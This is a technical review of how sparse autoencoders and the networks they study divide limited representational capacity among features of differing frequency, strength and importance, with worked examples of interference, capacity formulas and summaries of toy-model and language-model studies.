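# How sparse autoencoders and the models they read divide limited capacity among features of different salience

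## Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one to split that activity into parts a person can interpret. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internals produce its outputs. Networks appear to represent many more properties of their inputs than they have dimensions, so the properties share dimensions and interfere with one another. The autoencoder is meant to separate them, but its capacity is also limited. It is an open question how far either network gives more of its capacity to the properties that matter most.

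### Features as directions

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activation. An activation with d numbers can be pictured as an arrow in a d-dimensional space, with one axis for each neuron. Interpreting a layer one neuron at a time mostly fails in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron, in a small language model, that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

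Directions work better than neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and most of this research assumes that each feature has a direction of its own in activation space, which need not line up with any neuron. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, give the example of a language model's activation at the word "Canada", which one might expect to be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C", "noun" and so on. In symbols:

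$$x \approx \alpha_1 e_1 + \alpha_2 e_2 + \dots + \alpha_n e_n$$

Here x is the activation, e_i is the direction of feature i, and α_i is the feature's presence, meaning how strongly it is active on this input. On any one input, nearly all the presences are zero. The sum is simple, but the features may be complex. For example, a network may need several layers to establish that a word names a country.

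The definition of a feature is less settled than the formula suggests. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered several definitions and tentatively favoured a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a whole neuron. They admit that this is slightly circular. Researchers also disagree about whether one direction per concept is enough. The interpretability company Goodfire considers this straight-line assumption surprisingly powerful but unable to capture the curved, multidimensional structures inside networks. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examine the same doubt in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* Work on capacity mostly still assumes straight lines, so a unit that seems to represent a feature poorly may in fact represent one section of a curve fairly well.

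### More features than dimensions

In d dimensions, at most d directions can be mutually orthogonal. A network that gives each of d features one of these directions can read every feature exactly, without interference from the others. Superposition means storing more than d features by letting their directions overlap.

In the smallest case, which Elhage and colleagues describe, two features share one dimension, with one pointing up the axis and the other pointing down. Suppose only the upward feature is active, with presence 0.8. The activation is 0.8 and the reading for the downward feature is −0.8, a false reading that a ReLU (a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone) removes. One dimension can therefore represent both features, and the scheme fails only when they are active together. If their presences are 0.8 and 0.5, the activation is 0.3, so the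 network reads the first feature as 0.3 and the second as 0.

Whether two features should share a dimension depends on how often they are active together. If each is independently active on one input in twenty, they collide on one input in four hundred, whereas dropping the second feature would cause an error on one in twenty. When features are active most of the time, dropping the second is better. The ReLU also matters because it removes false readings that would remain in a purely linear network. Elhage and colleagues explain that a purely linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

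Larger spaces have much more room than this example suggests. The number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a layer with a few thousand dimensions can hold a vast number of features that overlap only slightly. Reading them back is possible in principle because of a result from compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics: one can often recover a long list of numbers from a much shorter projection of it, provided that nearly all the numbers are zero. However, other active features whose directions overlap with a feature's direction cause errors in reading it, which are called interference.

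Elhage and colleagues demonstrated all this in very small networks with synthetic data whose features they had chosen. They wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Superposition is now the standard working hypothesis for large models, but nobody has a true list of a large model's features to check it against.

### The sparse autoencoder

A researcher who opens up a trained network sees only the activations x. The directions and the presences are both unknown, and superposition rules out the shortcut of reading them off the neurons. A sparse autoencoder estimates the two together. In its usual form it has two steps:

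$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder computes one number for each of the autoencoder's units, called latents, and the function σ then sets most of those numbers to zero. The decoder multiplies the value of each latent that is still active by that latent's direction (a column of the matrix W_dec) and adds the results to give x̂, a reconstruction of the activation x. Training adjusts the matrices and the offsets b to make the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² small while few latents are active. Ideally, each latent's value matches the presence of some feature, and its column matches that feature's direction.

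A low reconstruction error does not show that a sparse autoencoder has found structure in a model's activations. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder could reconstruct every input perfectly with one active latent, by spreading its latents densely through the activation space, and would reveal no structure. Real autoencoders have finite width, but they can be very wide. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons using autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations.

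The average number of latents active on one input goes by the name L0. Researchers have several ways of keeping it low:

- An L1 penalty adds to the training loss a term proportional to the sum of the latents' values, which drives weak latents to zero and, as a side effect, shrinks the strong ones.
- TopK keeps the k largest latents on each input and zeroes the rest, so that k fixes L0 directly.
- BatchTopK applies the same rule to a whole batch of inputs at once, which lets one input use more latents than another while the average stays at k.
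- JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced to sparse autoencoders, gives each latent a learned threshold, passes values above it unchanged and sets values below it to zero.

Many papers use "feature" both for what the network represents and for the autoencoder's unit. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the unit a "latent", a useful distinction because the two often don't match. No fast general algorithm is known for working out exactly which features are active from a compressed activation. Bricken and colleagues chose the autoencoder partly because it is a weak method, since they worried that a stronger one might recover features that the network itself cannot read. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) accepts the argument that sparse coding can in principle recover features in superposition, and presents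 its own negative result as a measurement of how far practice falls short.

### Two allocations

Two separate divisions of limited room are going on, and it is easy to take evidence about one for evidence about the other.

The host model, meaning the network under study, learns during training how to divide its dimensions among features. A feature may get a whole dimension, part of one (two features on a single axis get half each), or none. The autoencoder divides its latents among features, along with a limited number of active slots on each input, and is trained on a different loss. Bricken and colleagues note that their autoencoder does not use information about a direction's downstream effects. Its loss therefore rises by the same amount whether it leaves out a large component that doesn't affect the host's answer or an equally large one that the answer depends on.

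The numbers in Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, make the separation concrete. Their host is Dora-VAE, a network that compresses 3D shapes and rebuilds them, and that describes each shape by 4,096 vectors of 64 dimensions. Their main autoencoder has 512 latents, of which on average eight are active on a vector. The 64 belongs to the host. The 512 and the eight were the researchers' choice, and they also trained versions with 256 and 1,024 latents and with four and sixteen active slots, all on the same unaltered host. (Their vocabulary runs the other way from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's: "latent" is their word for one of Dora-VAE's vectors, and "feature" covers what the autoencoder finds.)

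An autoencoder can mix features together even when the model it reads has no superposition. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a synthetic case with five orthogonal features in twenty dimensions, two of them active on an average input. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features perfectly. They then initialized another at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, which allowed slightly fewer active latents per input than there were active features. Four of its latents each took in a component of the fifth feature, which tended to be active at the same time as theirs.

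### Four measures of salience

In this literature, "important" can refer to at least four quantities. We use "salience" to cover all of them.

Frequency is the share of inputs on which a feature is active. Most latents are rarely active. In autoencoders with about 131,000 latents, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that fewer than 0.06 per cent were active on more than a tenth of tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads). Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that these very frequent latents, which researchers had suspected were by-products of training, often reflect something meaningful in the host model.

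A feature's strength is how large its presence is when it is active. Papers do not always separate strength from frequency. For example, the "average presence" in Miao and colleagues' main analysis is a mean over all the vectors of a shape, including those where the feature is absent, so it depends on both.

Loss weight is how heavily the host's training penalises an error in the feature. Elhage and colleagues could set it by hand, as the number I_i in the loss of their small networks:

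$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x_i')^2$$

In this formula, x_i is the true value of feature i and x_i′ is the network's reconstruction of it. Real networks don't come with these weights, so researchers have to infer them from the task or use something they can measure instead.

Researchers can measure a feature's impact, which is the change in the host's output error when they remove the feature entirely from an input. For Miao and colleagues, the output error is the mean squared error of the rebuilt shape. Impact depends on the input, so the same feature can have a high impact on one shape and a low impact on another. Impact can also understate how much the host uses a feature. Some removals in the Dora-VAE experiments changed little or nothing, which the researchers attributed to redundancy, since the remaining vectors carried enough information to rebuild the shape.

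A detector for floppy ears ranks high on loss weight but low on frequency. Elhage and colleagues suggest that it might be among the most important features in a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, because telling kinds of dog apart is central to the task. Yet most positions in most photographs show no dog's head. Training the host network therefore strongly favours representing the feature, while training an autoencoder on reconstruction error favours it only weakly, unless the feature is unusually strong when it appears.

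In practice the measures tend to be correlated, so they are harder to separate. Miao and colleagues found that impact rises with both frequency and average presence. A finding about "important features" may therefore reflect how common those features are.

### Two thresholds, and the claim to be tested

The word "threshold" can also refer to two different quantities. The autoencoder's firing threshold is the value that a latent's input must exceed before the latent becomes active. To find the host's transition point, researchers remove a feature from an activation in small steps and plot the host's output error against the fraction removed. The transition point is the fraction at which the error on this ablation-response curve has reached half of its total rise.

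Suppose a latent has a firing threshold of 0.5 and a value of 2 on some input. Researchers subtract a growing fraction of that 2 from the host's activation, along the latent's direction, and pass the result through the rest of the host. If the error has completed half of its total rise when they have subtracted 40 per cent, the transition point is 0.4, and 1.2 of the original 2 remains. Crossing the 0.5 threshold need not have any particular effect, because the autoencoder does not run again after the subtraction. But the autoencoder supplies the direction and the starting value, so a badly fitted one can distort the measured transition point.

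Miao and colleagues reported that the transition points of high-impact removals in Dora-VAE cluster around one half, while those of low-impact removals form two groups, one above one half and one below. They proposed that the model protects its high-impact features by shifting interference onto low-impact ones, and that it does this separately for each input.

Miao and colleagues observed the two groups, but the shifting of interference is their conjecture, introduced with "we speculate" and "we hypothesize". The abstract of their December 2025 preprint refers to prioritising the "saliency" of features, while the 2026 conference version refers to "high-importance features". Both versions sort the removals into high and low by impact, not by loss weight, frequency or strength.

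## How overlapping features interfere with one another

### The size of the error

The simplest way to read a feature from an activation is to measure how far the activation extends along the feature's direction. This means taking the dot product of the two: multiply them entry by entry and add up the results. If every direction has length 1, the reading for feature i is

$$e_i \cdot x = \alpha_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_j \,(e_i \cdot e_j)$$

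The first term is the feature's true presence and the second is interference. Each other active feature adds its own presence multiplied by e_i · e_j, the overlap between the two directions, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Inactive features add nothing, however much their directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a third term for any part of the activation that is not a sum of features.

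Random directions give a rough idea of how large the error is. Positive and negative overlaps are equally likely, so the average overlap is zero. The average squared overlap is 1/d, because the squares of a unit vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special. If k other features are active, each with presence 1, the error is a sum of k such overlaps. Their variances add up to k/d, so the standard deviation of the error is about

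$$\sqrt{k/d}$$

The noise comes to 0.33 with 7 other active features in 64 dimensions, which are roughly the conditions in Miao and colleagues' experiments on Dora-VAE. It comes to 0.15 with 49 others in 2,304 dimensions, the width of Google's small language model Gemma 2 2B. When presences differ, the sum of their squares replaces k, so one feature with presence 5 adds as much noise as 25 features with presence 1.

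Training can produce directions that overlap less than random ones, but the average improvement is small when features far outnumber dimensions. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of n(n − d)/d on the sum of squared overlaps over all ordered pairs of n unit directions in d dimensions. For 512 features in 64 dimensions, the average squared overlap is therefore at least 0.0137, compared with 0.0156 for random directions. The best possible arrangement would lower the typical error only from 0.33 to 0.31.

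Training has more freedom over which pairs overlap. It can protect a few features from interference while adding little overlap among the rest, but protecting many adds much more. If one of the 512 features gets a dimension to itself, the other 511 have to fit into the remaining 63 dimensions, and the minimum average squared overlap among them rises by about 2 per cent. If 32 features get dimensions to themselves, the minimum for the other 480, which have to fit into 32 dimensions, more than doubles.

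### Equal overlap, unequal damage

Overlap is symmetric, since e_i · e_j = e_j · e_i, but the errors it causes also depend on the features' presences. Suppose two features overlap by 0.2 and are active together with presences 5 and 1. The strong feature shifts the reading of the weak one by 5 × 0.2 = 1.0, so the weak feature reads as 2 instead of 1, an error of 100 per cent. The weak feature shifts the reading of the strong one by 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, an error of 4 per cent. The weak feature's relative error is 25 times as large, which is the square of the ratio between the presences.

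Differences in how often features are active add a similar asymmetry. Suppose two features are independent, with one active on half of all inputs and the other on 1%. The frequent feature interferes with the rare one on half of the inputs where the rare one is active, while the rare feature interferes with the frequent one on only 1% of the inputs where the frequent one is active.

Weak and rare features would therefore have less accurate readings even in a network that did nothing to allocate interference, so noisier readings of unimportant features aren't enough to show that a network protects its important ones. That claim needs evidence that the important features' directions overlap less than one would otherwise expect, or that the errors in unimportant features are larger than one would expect from how strongly and how often features are active.

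A network can also protect a feature without moving its direction, by reading it along a different direction from the one that stores it. In the example above, a later layer could read the weak feature along a slightly tilted direction that is perpendicular to the strong feature, which removes the strong feature's interference completely. The tilted direction has to be about 2 per cent longer to give the weak feature its correct value, so it picks up slightly more noise from everything else. This method can completely remove interference from at most d − 1 other features, and a crowded layer stores many more than that. A test of allocation that measures only the overlaps between stored directions would miss this kind of protection.

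Two latents in a sparse autoencoder can also affect each other unequally. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, point out that latent j's effect on the encoder's value for latent i depends on the overlap between i's encoder direction and j's decoder direction. Latent i's effect on j depends on a different overlap, between j's encoder direction and i's decoder direction.

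### What a ReLU and a negative bias remove

A ReLU removes negative interference on an inactive feature but lets positive interference through. The usual remedy is a negative bias, which subtracts a small constant from each reading before the ReLU so that small false readings become zero.

A ReLU can recover much more of a feature than a purely linear reading can. Shi and colleagues calculate the difference for two independent features that point in opposite directions along one axis, each either absent (0) or present (1). The best linear reading explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. If each feature is present on one input in twenty, a reading with a ReLU explains about 95 per cent. A low score for a linear reading is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't represent a feature.

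Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, solved a version of the toy model of Elhage and colleagues in which no feature is special: all are equally frequent, equally strong and equally weighted in the loss. When the number of features is large, the interference on each reading is a sum of very many small terms, and it behaves like Gaussian noise. The activation fully determines this noise, but a decoder that handles each reading separately has no way to work out what it is and subtract it. The individual overlaps stop mattering, and three numbers describe the whole network: the multiplier a on a feature's own presence, the bias b, and the size of the noise ν. The output for a feature is

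$$\hat{\alpha} = \text{ReLU}\big(a(\alpha + \nu) + b\big)$$

In a trained model with 512 features, each active on 4.5 per cent of inputs, Cowsik and colleagues measured a multiplier of about 1.29 and a bias of about −0.18. With these values, the filter removes any interference below 0.14 when a feature is absent. When a feature is present and there is no interference, the filter turns a presence of 1 into 1.11, leaves 0.62 unchanged, reduces 0.2 to 0.08, and turns anything below 0.14 into zero. Training produces this distortion because features are absent far more often than they are present, so false readings on absent features would otherwise dominate the loss.

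Cowsik and colleagues also constructed weights by hand with the same three properties, and these weights matched the loss of the trained networks. They argue that replacing the ReLU with any other function that acts on each reading separately could reduce the loss by at most a constant factor.

As the number of features in this model grew, the multiplier, the bias and the amount of noise became nearly the same for every feature, so the network did not allocate more capacity to some features than to others. Features still fared worst when they were only weakly present, because the noise was larger relative to the signal and the bias removed the weakest signals altogether. The best bias depends on how the noise compares with the typical strength of a signal, so a network with noisier readings has to discard more of its weak signals.

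### Frequent features and correlated features

The average error from an overlap depends on how often the overlap causes an error. With a linear reading, the average squared error that feature j adds to feature i is the squared overlap times j's frequency times j's average squared presence when active. At an overlap of 0.2 and a presence of 1, a feature that is active on half of all inputs adds 0.02, while one that is active on one input in a thousand adds 0.00004, or 500 times less. A ReLU and a bias change these figures by removing many of the errors on inactive features, but frequent features still interfere with others more often.

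Training can therefore lower the loss by keeping other features away from frequent ones, even if every feature has the same loss weight. This makes capacity allocation harder to interpret. A frequent feature may overlap little with others because errors in it add a lot to the loss, or because it would otherwise interfere with many readings of other features. Measuring only the overlaps can't distinguish these explanations.

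All this assumes that features occur independently, but real features often don't. Two features that never occur together avoid the collisions that make sharing capacity harmful. Two that often occur together can benefit even more from sharing, because their interference may be useful.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues demonstrated this with real text in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026). For each passage in a collection of Wikipedia articles, they recorded as a list of ones and zeros which of the 10,000 most frequent words appeared, leaving out words such as "the" and "of". They then trained a small network to compress and reconstruct these lists. Each word serves as a feature, so the true features are known, and their correlations are those of ordinary writing. In the trained network, the direction for "December" overlaps with the direction for "Christmas". When "December"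 appears, it raises the reading for "Christmas", which usually improves the reconstruction because the two words often appear in the same passage. If all twelve months appear, their contributions to "Christmas" cancel out.

In the ideal case, where the data vary along no more directions than the network has dimensions, the interference on a feature is exactly proportional to the feature's own value, so the feature's direction can be short. For example, a direction of length 0.6 returns only 0.36 of the true value, and correlated features supply the other 0.64. Most networks train with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favors short directions. A network that filters interference out needs a direction of about unit length for each feature, so the squared lengths for 10,000 words add up to about 10,000. The total is only 200 for a network with 200 dimensions that relies on correlations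 instead.

The results fit this account. Words with related meanings formed clear clusters at 200 dimensions and weaker ones at 800, but the clear clusters returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. In a smaller experiment with twelve synthetic features whose correlations formed a circle, networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle. Networks with six to ten dimensions arranged them in opposite pairs, and the ReLU filtered out interference. Both methods can work in the same network, where correlations make most of the interference helpful and a ReLU removes much of the rest.

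If the weak feature nearly always accompanies the strong one, part of the shift of 1.0 in the earlier example may be a correct prediction that the weak feature is present, rather than damage. The prediction is wrong on inputs where the usual correlation doesn't hold, such as a passage about December that has nothing to do with Christmas.

Correlations also determine which features overlap. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) trained ten toy networks under each of several conditions and compared the overlaps between the same pairs of features across networks. With six features in two dimensions, the average correlation between two networks' overlaps was 0.18 when the inputs were uncorrelated and 0.92 when all the inputs were correlated. With 90 features in 30 dimensions, the figures were 0.17 and 0.80. When features are independent, chance largely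 determines which of them interfere with one another. Repeated training runs can help separate chance from a tendency to protect particular features.

### Do overlaps carry information?

*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) argues that a network stores two kinds of information in the same activations: which concepts are present and how they combine. For example, "surprise" suggests joy when combined with "birthday" but anxiety when combined with "diagnosis". The paper rejects the idea that directions overlap mainly because space is limited. If overlaps help represent how concepts combine, a method that treats them as noise would discard information the network uses.

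Claflin trained an autoencoder with 50,000 latents on a middle layer of the language model OpenLLaMA-3B, then added a second module that predicted the autoencoder's remaining error from its latents. The module had a linear part, which adds up contributions from single latents, and a nonlinear part, which multiplies latents together. Adding the module reduced the error by 23 per cent. Training the autoencoder and the module together from the start reduced the error by 41 per cent relative to an ordinary autoencoder.

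These figures support the hypothesis less than they seem to. The linear part accounted for 95.5 per cent of the first improvement, but it is a weighted sum of latents, which an autoencoder's decoder already computes. Most of the gain could therefore come from correcting a poorly fitted decoder. Claflin also acknowledges that a much larger autoencoder might learn some of these combinations. Only the remaining 4.5 per cent involves products of latents, where any information about how concepts combine would have to appear.

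There is some evidence for that smaller part. Claflin altered one unit derived from the nonlinear module and found that its effect on the model's word predictions depended jointly on formality and emotion (p = 0.027). But Claflin had chosen this unit from 7,500 because it responded strongly to those same two properties, so a single result at that significance level is weak evidence. The jointly trained autoencoder's directions were also about as close to orthogonal as the ordinary one's, so the experiment doesn't show that the improvement is related to overlap. A combination such as "happy surprise" could also be explained conventionally, as a further feature with its own direction.

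The work of Prieto and colleagues supports a weaker version of the objection. In their networks, overlaps carry information about which features tend to occur together. This doesn't require a separate code for relations, and other overlaps in the same network could still be noise.

### Measuring interference in trained models

Because nobody knows the true features of a trained model, the measurements published in 2025 and 2026 mostly rely on sparse autoencoders.

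Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate how many features a layer is effectively using. They add up each latent's values over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives the latent a share p_i. They then compute

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad \psi = F/N$$

where N is the number of neurons in the layer. The exponent is the Shannon entropy of the shares. Four latents with equal shares give F = 4, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could hold the features without interference. If ψ is above 1, the layer is compressing its features beyond that point and has to lose some information, which is what they mean by lossy compression.

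In toy models, where the correct value is known, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with that value. In Pythia-70M, a small open language model, ψ was highest in the early MLP layers and then declined. Dropout, a training method that randomly switches neurons off, reduced ψ. Adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to mislead the network, increased the number of effective features when the task was simple and the network had spare capacity, but decreased it when the task was hard or the network was small.

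However, F depends only on how active the latents are, not on their directions, so two sets of latents with identical activity but very different overlaps would get the same score. F can indicate that a layer is crowded, but not which features interfere with one another. The shares also combine how often a latent is active with how strongly, and they don't measure its impact.

Costa and Tolooshams include the directions. Their "effective interference" between two latents is the product of three quantities:

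$$I_{ij} = \rho_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij}$$

Here ρ is the overlap between the latents' decoder directions, π is the share of inputs on which both are active, and M is the average product of their values on those inputs. If the two features with presences 5 and 1 and an overlap of 0.2 are active together on one input in a hundred, the result is 0.2 × 0.01 × 5 = 0.01. Two features that both have presence 1 and are active together on one input in twenty also give 0.01 at the same overlap. Because a rare, strong interaction can give the same result as a frequent, weak one, Costa and Tolooshams report the three factors separately. The measure gives each pair a single number, so it doesn't show which of the two latents has the larger relative error.

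Among several kinds of autoencoder trained on Pythia-160M, those with tightly constrained encoders reduced the overlap specifically between latents that were active together. Those whose encoders had their own biases, scales or directions kept more of the positive overlaps. Measured interference therefore depends partly on the autoencoder's design, even when the host model is the same.

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, changed the overlap between features and observed the effect on the language model's output. They took an autoencoder with 65,536 latents, 20 active at a time, and trained it further with a penalty on overlap between decoder directions. They then inserted it halfway through Gemma 2 2B, so that the later layers received only its output, and fine-tuned the language model around it on mathematics problems. Without the penalty, the directions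 stayed much less orthogonal, so ordinary training had not removed the overlap by itself.

For the main test, they identified twelve latents that responded to men's first names. While the model solved a word problem about one man, they switched off the latent for his name and switched on the latent for a different name, in 3,960 combinations of names and problems. With the strongest penalty, the new name appeared in the answer 74.9 per cent of the time, compared with 62.2 per cent without a penalty. Accuracy did not change significantly.

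The evidence that the rest of the answer stayed intact is weaker. Miller and colleagues measured how much of the original wording survived the swap, and the share rose only from 0.763 without a penalty to 0.773 with the strongest one. It fell to 0.746 and 0.730 with two milder penalties. A comparison of which latents were active before and after the swap showed the same pattern. The arithmetic didn't depend on the swapped names, so the stable accuracy doesn't show that one could change a feature the calculation depends on without disturbing the others. Because Miller and colleagues retrained the language model around the autoencoder, their results show that a model can work with less overlap, but not how interference was distributed in the original Gemma.

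## How training divides a model's dimensions by importance

Small networks trained on synthetic data show most clearly how training divides dimensions among features, because researchers choose the features and set the importance of each one.

### A feature's share of a dimension

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself. Let w_i be the vector that the network adds to its activation for each unit of feature i's presence. This vector can have any length. The capacity is

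$$C_i = \frac{(w_i \cdot w_i)^2}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

The numerator of a feature's capacity is the fourth power of the length of the feature's vector. The denominator is the sum of the squared inner products of that vector with every feature's vector, including its own. A feature whose vector is perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1. If the network doesn't store a feature, its vector is zero and its capacity counts as 0. Elhage and colleagues call this quantity "feature dimensionality".

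For vectors of length 1, the numerator is 1 and the capacity depends only on the angles:

| Arrangement | Dimensions | Denominator | Capacity of each feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposite vectors (an antipodal pair) | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Three vectors at 120 degrees | 2 | 1 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.5 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Five vectors in a regular pentagon | 2 | 1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 2.5 | 2/5 | 2 |
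| Four vectors in a tetrahedron | 3 | 1 + 3 × 0.111 = 1.33 | 3/4 | 3 |

In every row the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the total can never be larger. It can be smaller if the vectors are arranged inefficiently. For example, two unit vectors at 45 degrees in a plane have a capacity of 2/3 each, for a total of 4/3, whereas two perpendicular vectors would have a capacity of 1 each.

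Features can also share a dimension unequally. If two features have opposite vectors of lengths 1 and 0.5, their capacities are 0.8 and 0.2. Scherlis and colleagues show that when an arrangement uses all the available capacity, its features fall into groups that don't interfere with one another. Within a group, as in this example, each feature's capacity is proportional to the squared length of its vector.

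Capacity measures how much room a feature has, which can differ from how accurately the model recovers it. When features are uncorrelated and vary equally, a feature's capacity is the share of its variance that a linear reading along its own vector explains. For each feature in an antipodal pair, that share is only half, even when a ReLU recovers more. The formula also squares the inner products, so their sign has no effect. Two features that point the same way therefore also have a capacity of 1/2 each, although a ReLU can tell only the antipodal pair apart.

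### Dividing a fixed total

The total is limited, so giving one feature more capacity means giving others less. Suppose a network stores features A and B partially, and an extra hundredth of a dimension would lower the loss by 3 units if it went to A and by 2 if it went to B. Moving that hundredth from B to A would then improve the network, so the current division isn't the best one. At the best division, no such move helps:

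$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial C_i} \;\begin{cases} = \lambda & \text{if } 0 < C_i < 1 \\ \ge \lambda & \text{if } C_i = 1 \\ \le \lambda & \text{if } C_i = 0 \end{cases}$$

The left side is the marginal return, meaning how much the loss falls per unit of extra capacity. Every feature with partial capacity has the same marginal return, λ. The return can be higher than λ for a feature with a whole dimension, because that feature can't gain any more capacity. For a feature with no capacity, the return on the first small amount would be at most λ.

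The rule assumes that extra capacity never increases the loss and that, for any division of capacity within the limits, some set of vectors produces it. Scherlis and colleagues prove the second assumption for the formula above.

Whether features share dimensions depends on how the benefit of extra capacity changes as a feature gets more of it. If the benefit shrinks, it is better to give a feature part of a dimension and leave the rest for another. Splitting a dimension is wasteful if the benefit grows instead, so each feature gets a whole dimension or none.

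Scherlis and colleagues worked out these returns exactly for a small network with squared activations. The network has to compute a weighted sum of squared inputs, $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, with fewer neurons than inputs. The weight v_i sets how much feature i contributes to the correct answer, so it is closer to impact than to loss weight. If the inputs are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

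$$L = (k-1)\sum_i \big(\|w_i\|^2 - v_i\big)^2 + 2\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2$$

The first sum measures errors in each feature's own contribution, and the second measures interference. Here k is the kurtosis of the inputs, which is high when most of their variation comes from rare, large values. Since k multiplies only the first sum, the sparser the inputs, the more worthwhile it is to represent additional features and accept some interference.

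The dividing line is a kurtosis of 3, the value for a normal distribution. At or below it, the best network with D neurons gives one dimension each to the D features with the largest weights and ignores the rest. Above it, the best division is

$$C_i = \frac{(k-1)\,v_i/\mu - 2}{k-3}$$

with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1. The constant μ makes the capacities add up to D. If a feature is active on a fraction p of inputs, with values spread evenly around zero, its kurtosis is 9/(5p), so partial capacity pays when p is below 0.6.

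At p = 0.05, for example, the kurtosis is 36. If two features with weights 1 and 0.2 compete for one dimension, the first gets 0.87 of it and the second gets 0.13. The second would get nothing if its weight were below 0.057. If six features compete for three dimensions and five of them have equal weights, the sixth gets its own dimension once its weight is 2.3 times that of the others. The network drops it if its weight is below about 0.09 times theirs.

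### The toy models of Elhage and colleagues

The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained have a different task: they compress a list of features and then restore it. The network multiplies n feature values by a matrix W to get m numbers, with m smaller than n. It then multiplies by the same matrix transposed, adds a bias and applies a ReLU:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf T}h + b)$$

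Each feature value is zero with a set probability and otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error in each feature multiplied by that feature's loss weight.

In one experiment, 20 features shared 5 dimensions, and each feature had 0.7 times the loss weight of the one before. Without the ReLU, the network always stored only the five most important features. With the ReLU, it did the same as long as features were active most of the time. When features were active less often, the network stored more of them, with overlapping vectors. The overlap appeared first among the less important features and affected the most important ones last. Results were similar with 80 features in 20 dimensions.

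To separate the effects of importance and sparsity, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension. They fixed one feature's loss weight at 1 and varied the other's from 0.1 to 10. They also varied how often each feature was active, from every input to one in a hundred. They trained ten networks for each combination and discarded the one with the highest loss. The resulting phase diagram has three regions, in which the network ignores the varied feature, stores it in the opposite direction to the other feature, or gives it the whole dimension. The best solution changes abruptly at the borders between these regions.

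### Two features in one dimension

It is easy to calculate when a network without a bias will ignore a feature and when it will represent it in a dimension shared with another feature. Suppose features A and B have loss weights 1 and r, where r ≤ 1, and each is independently active with probability p.

If the network stores only A, it loses B's whole value whenever B is active. The average square of a value spread uniformly between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so the expected loss is

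$$\frac{rp}{3}$$

If the network stores A and B as opposite vectors of length 1, it makes no error when only one is active. When both are active, each reading falls short by the smaller of the two values. In the earlier example with presences of 0.8 and 0.5, both readings are 0.5 too low. The average square of the smaller value is 1/6, and both features are active with probability p², so the expected loss is

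$$\frac{p^2(1+r)}{6}$$

Sharing is better when

$$p < \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

If feature B has a tenth of feature A's loss weight, sharing a dimension between them gives a lower loss than dropping B when the features are active on less than 18 per cent of inputs. At a hundredth of A's weight, the limit is about 2 per cent. If the weights are equal, sharing gives a lower loss at any frequency below 100 per cent.

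When A and B share a dimension, they have the same absolute error on every input where they collide, even if A matters ten times as much. In this arrangement, A's greater importance can prevent B from sharing the dimension, but it doesn't reduce A's error once they share it.

Changing the lengths of the vectors can reduce A's error while raising B's. With r = 0.1 and p = 0.1, shortening B's vector by 5 per cent reduces the total loss by about 2 per cent. A's average squared error falls by 5 per cent and B's rises by 27 per cent. A's capacity rises only from 0.50 to 0.53, and B's falls from 0.50 to 0.47, so a small difference in capacity can accompany a much larger difference in error.

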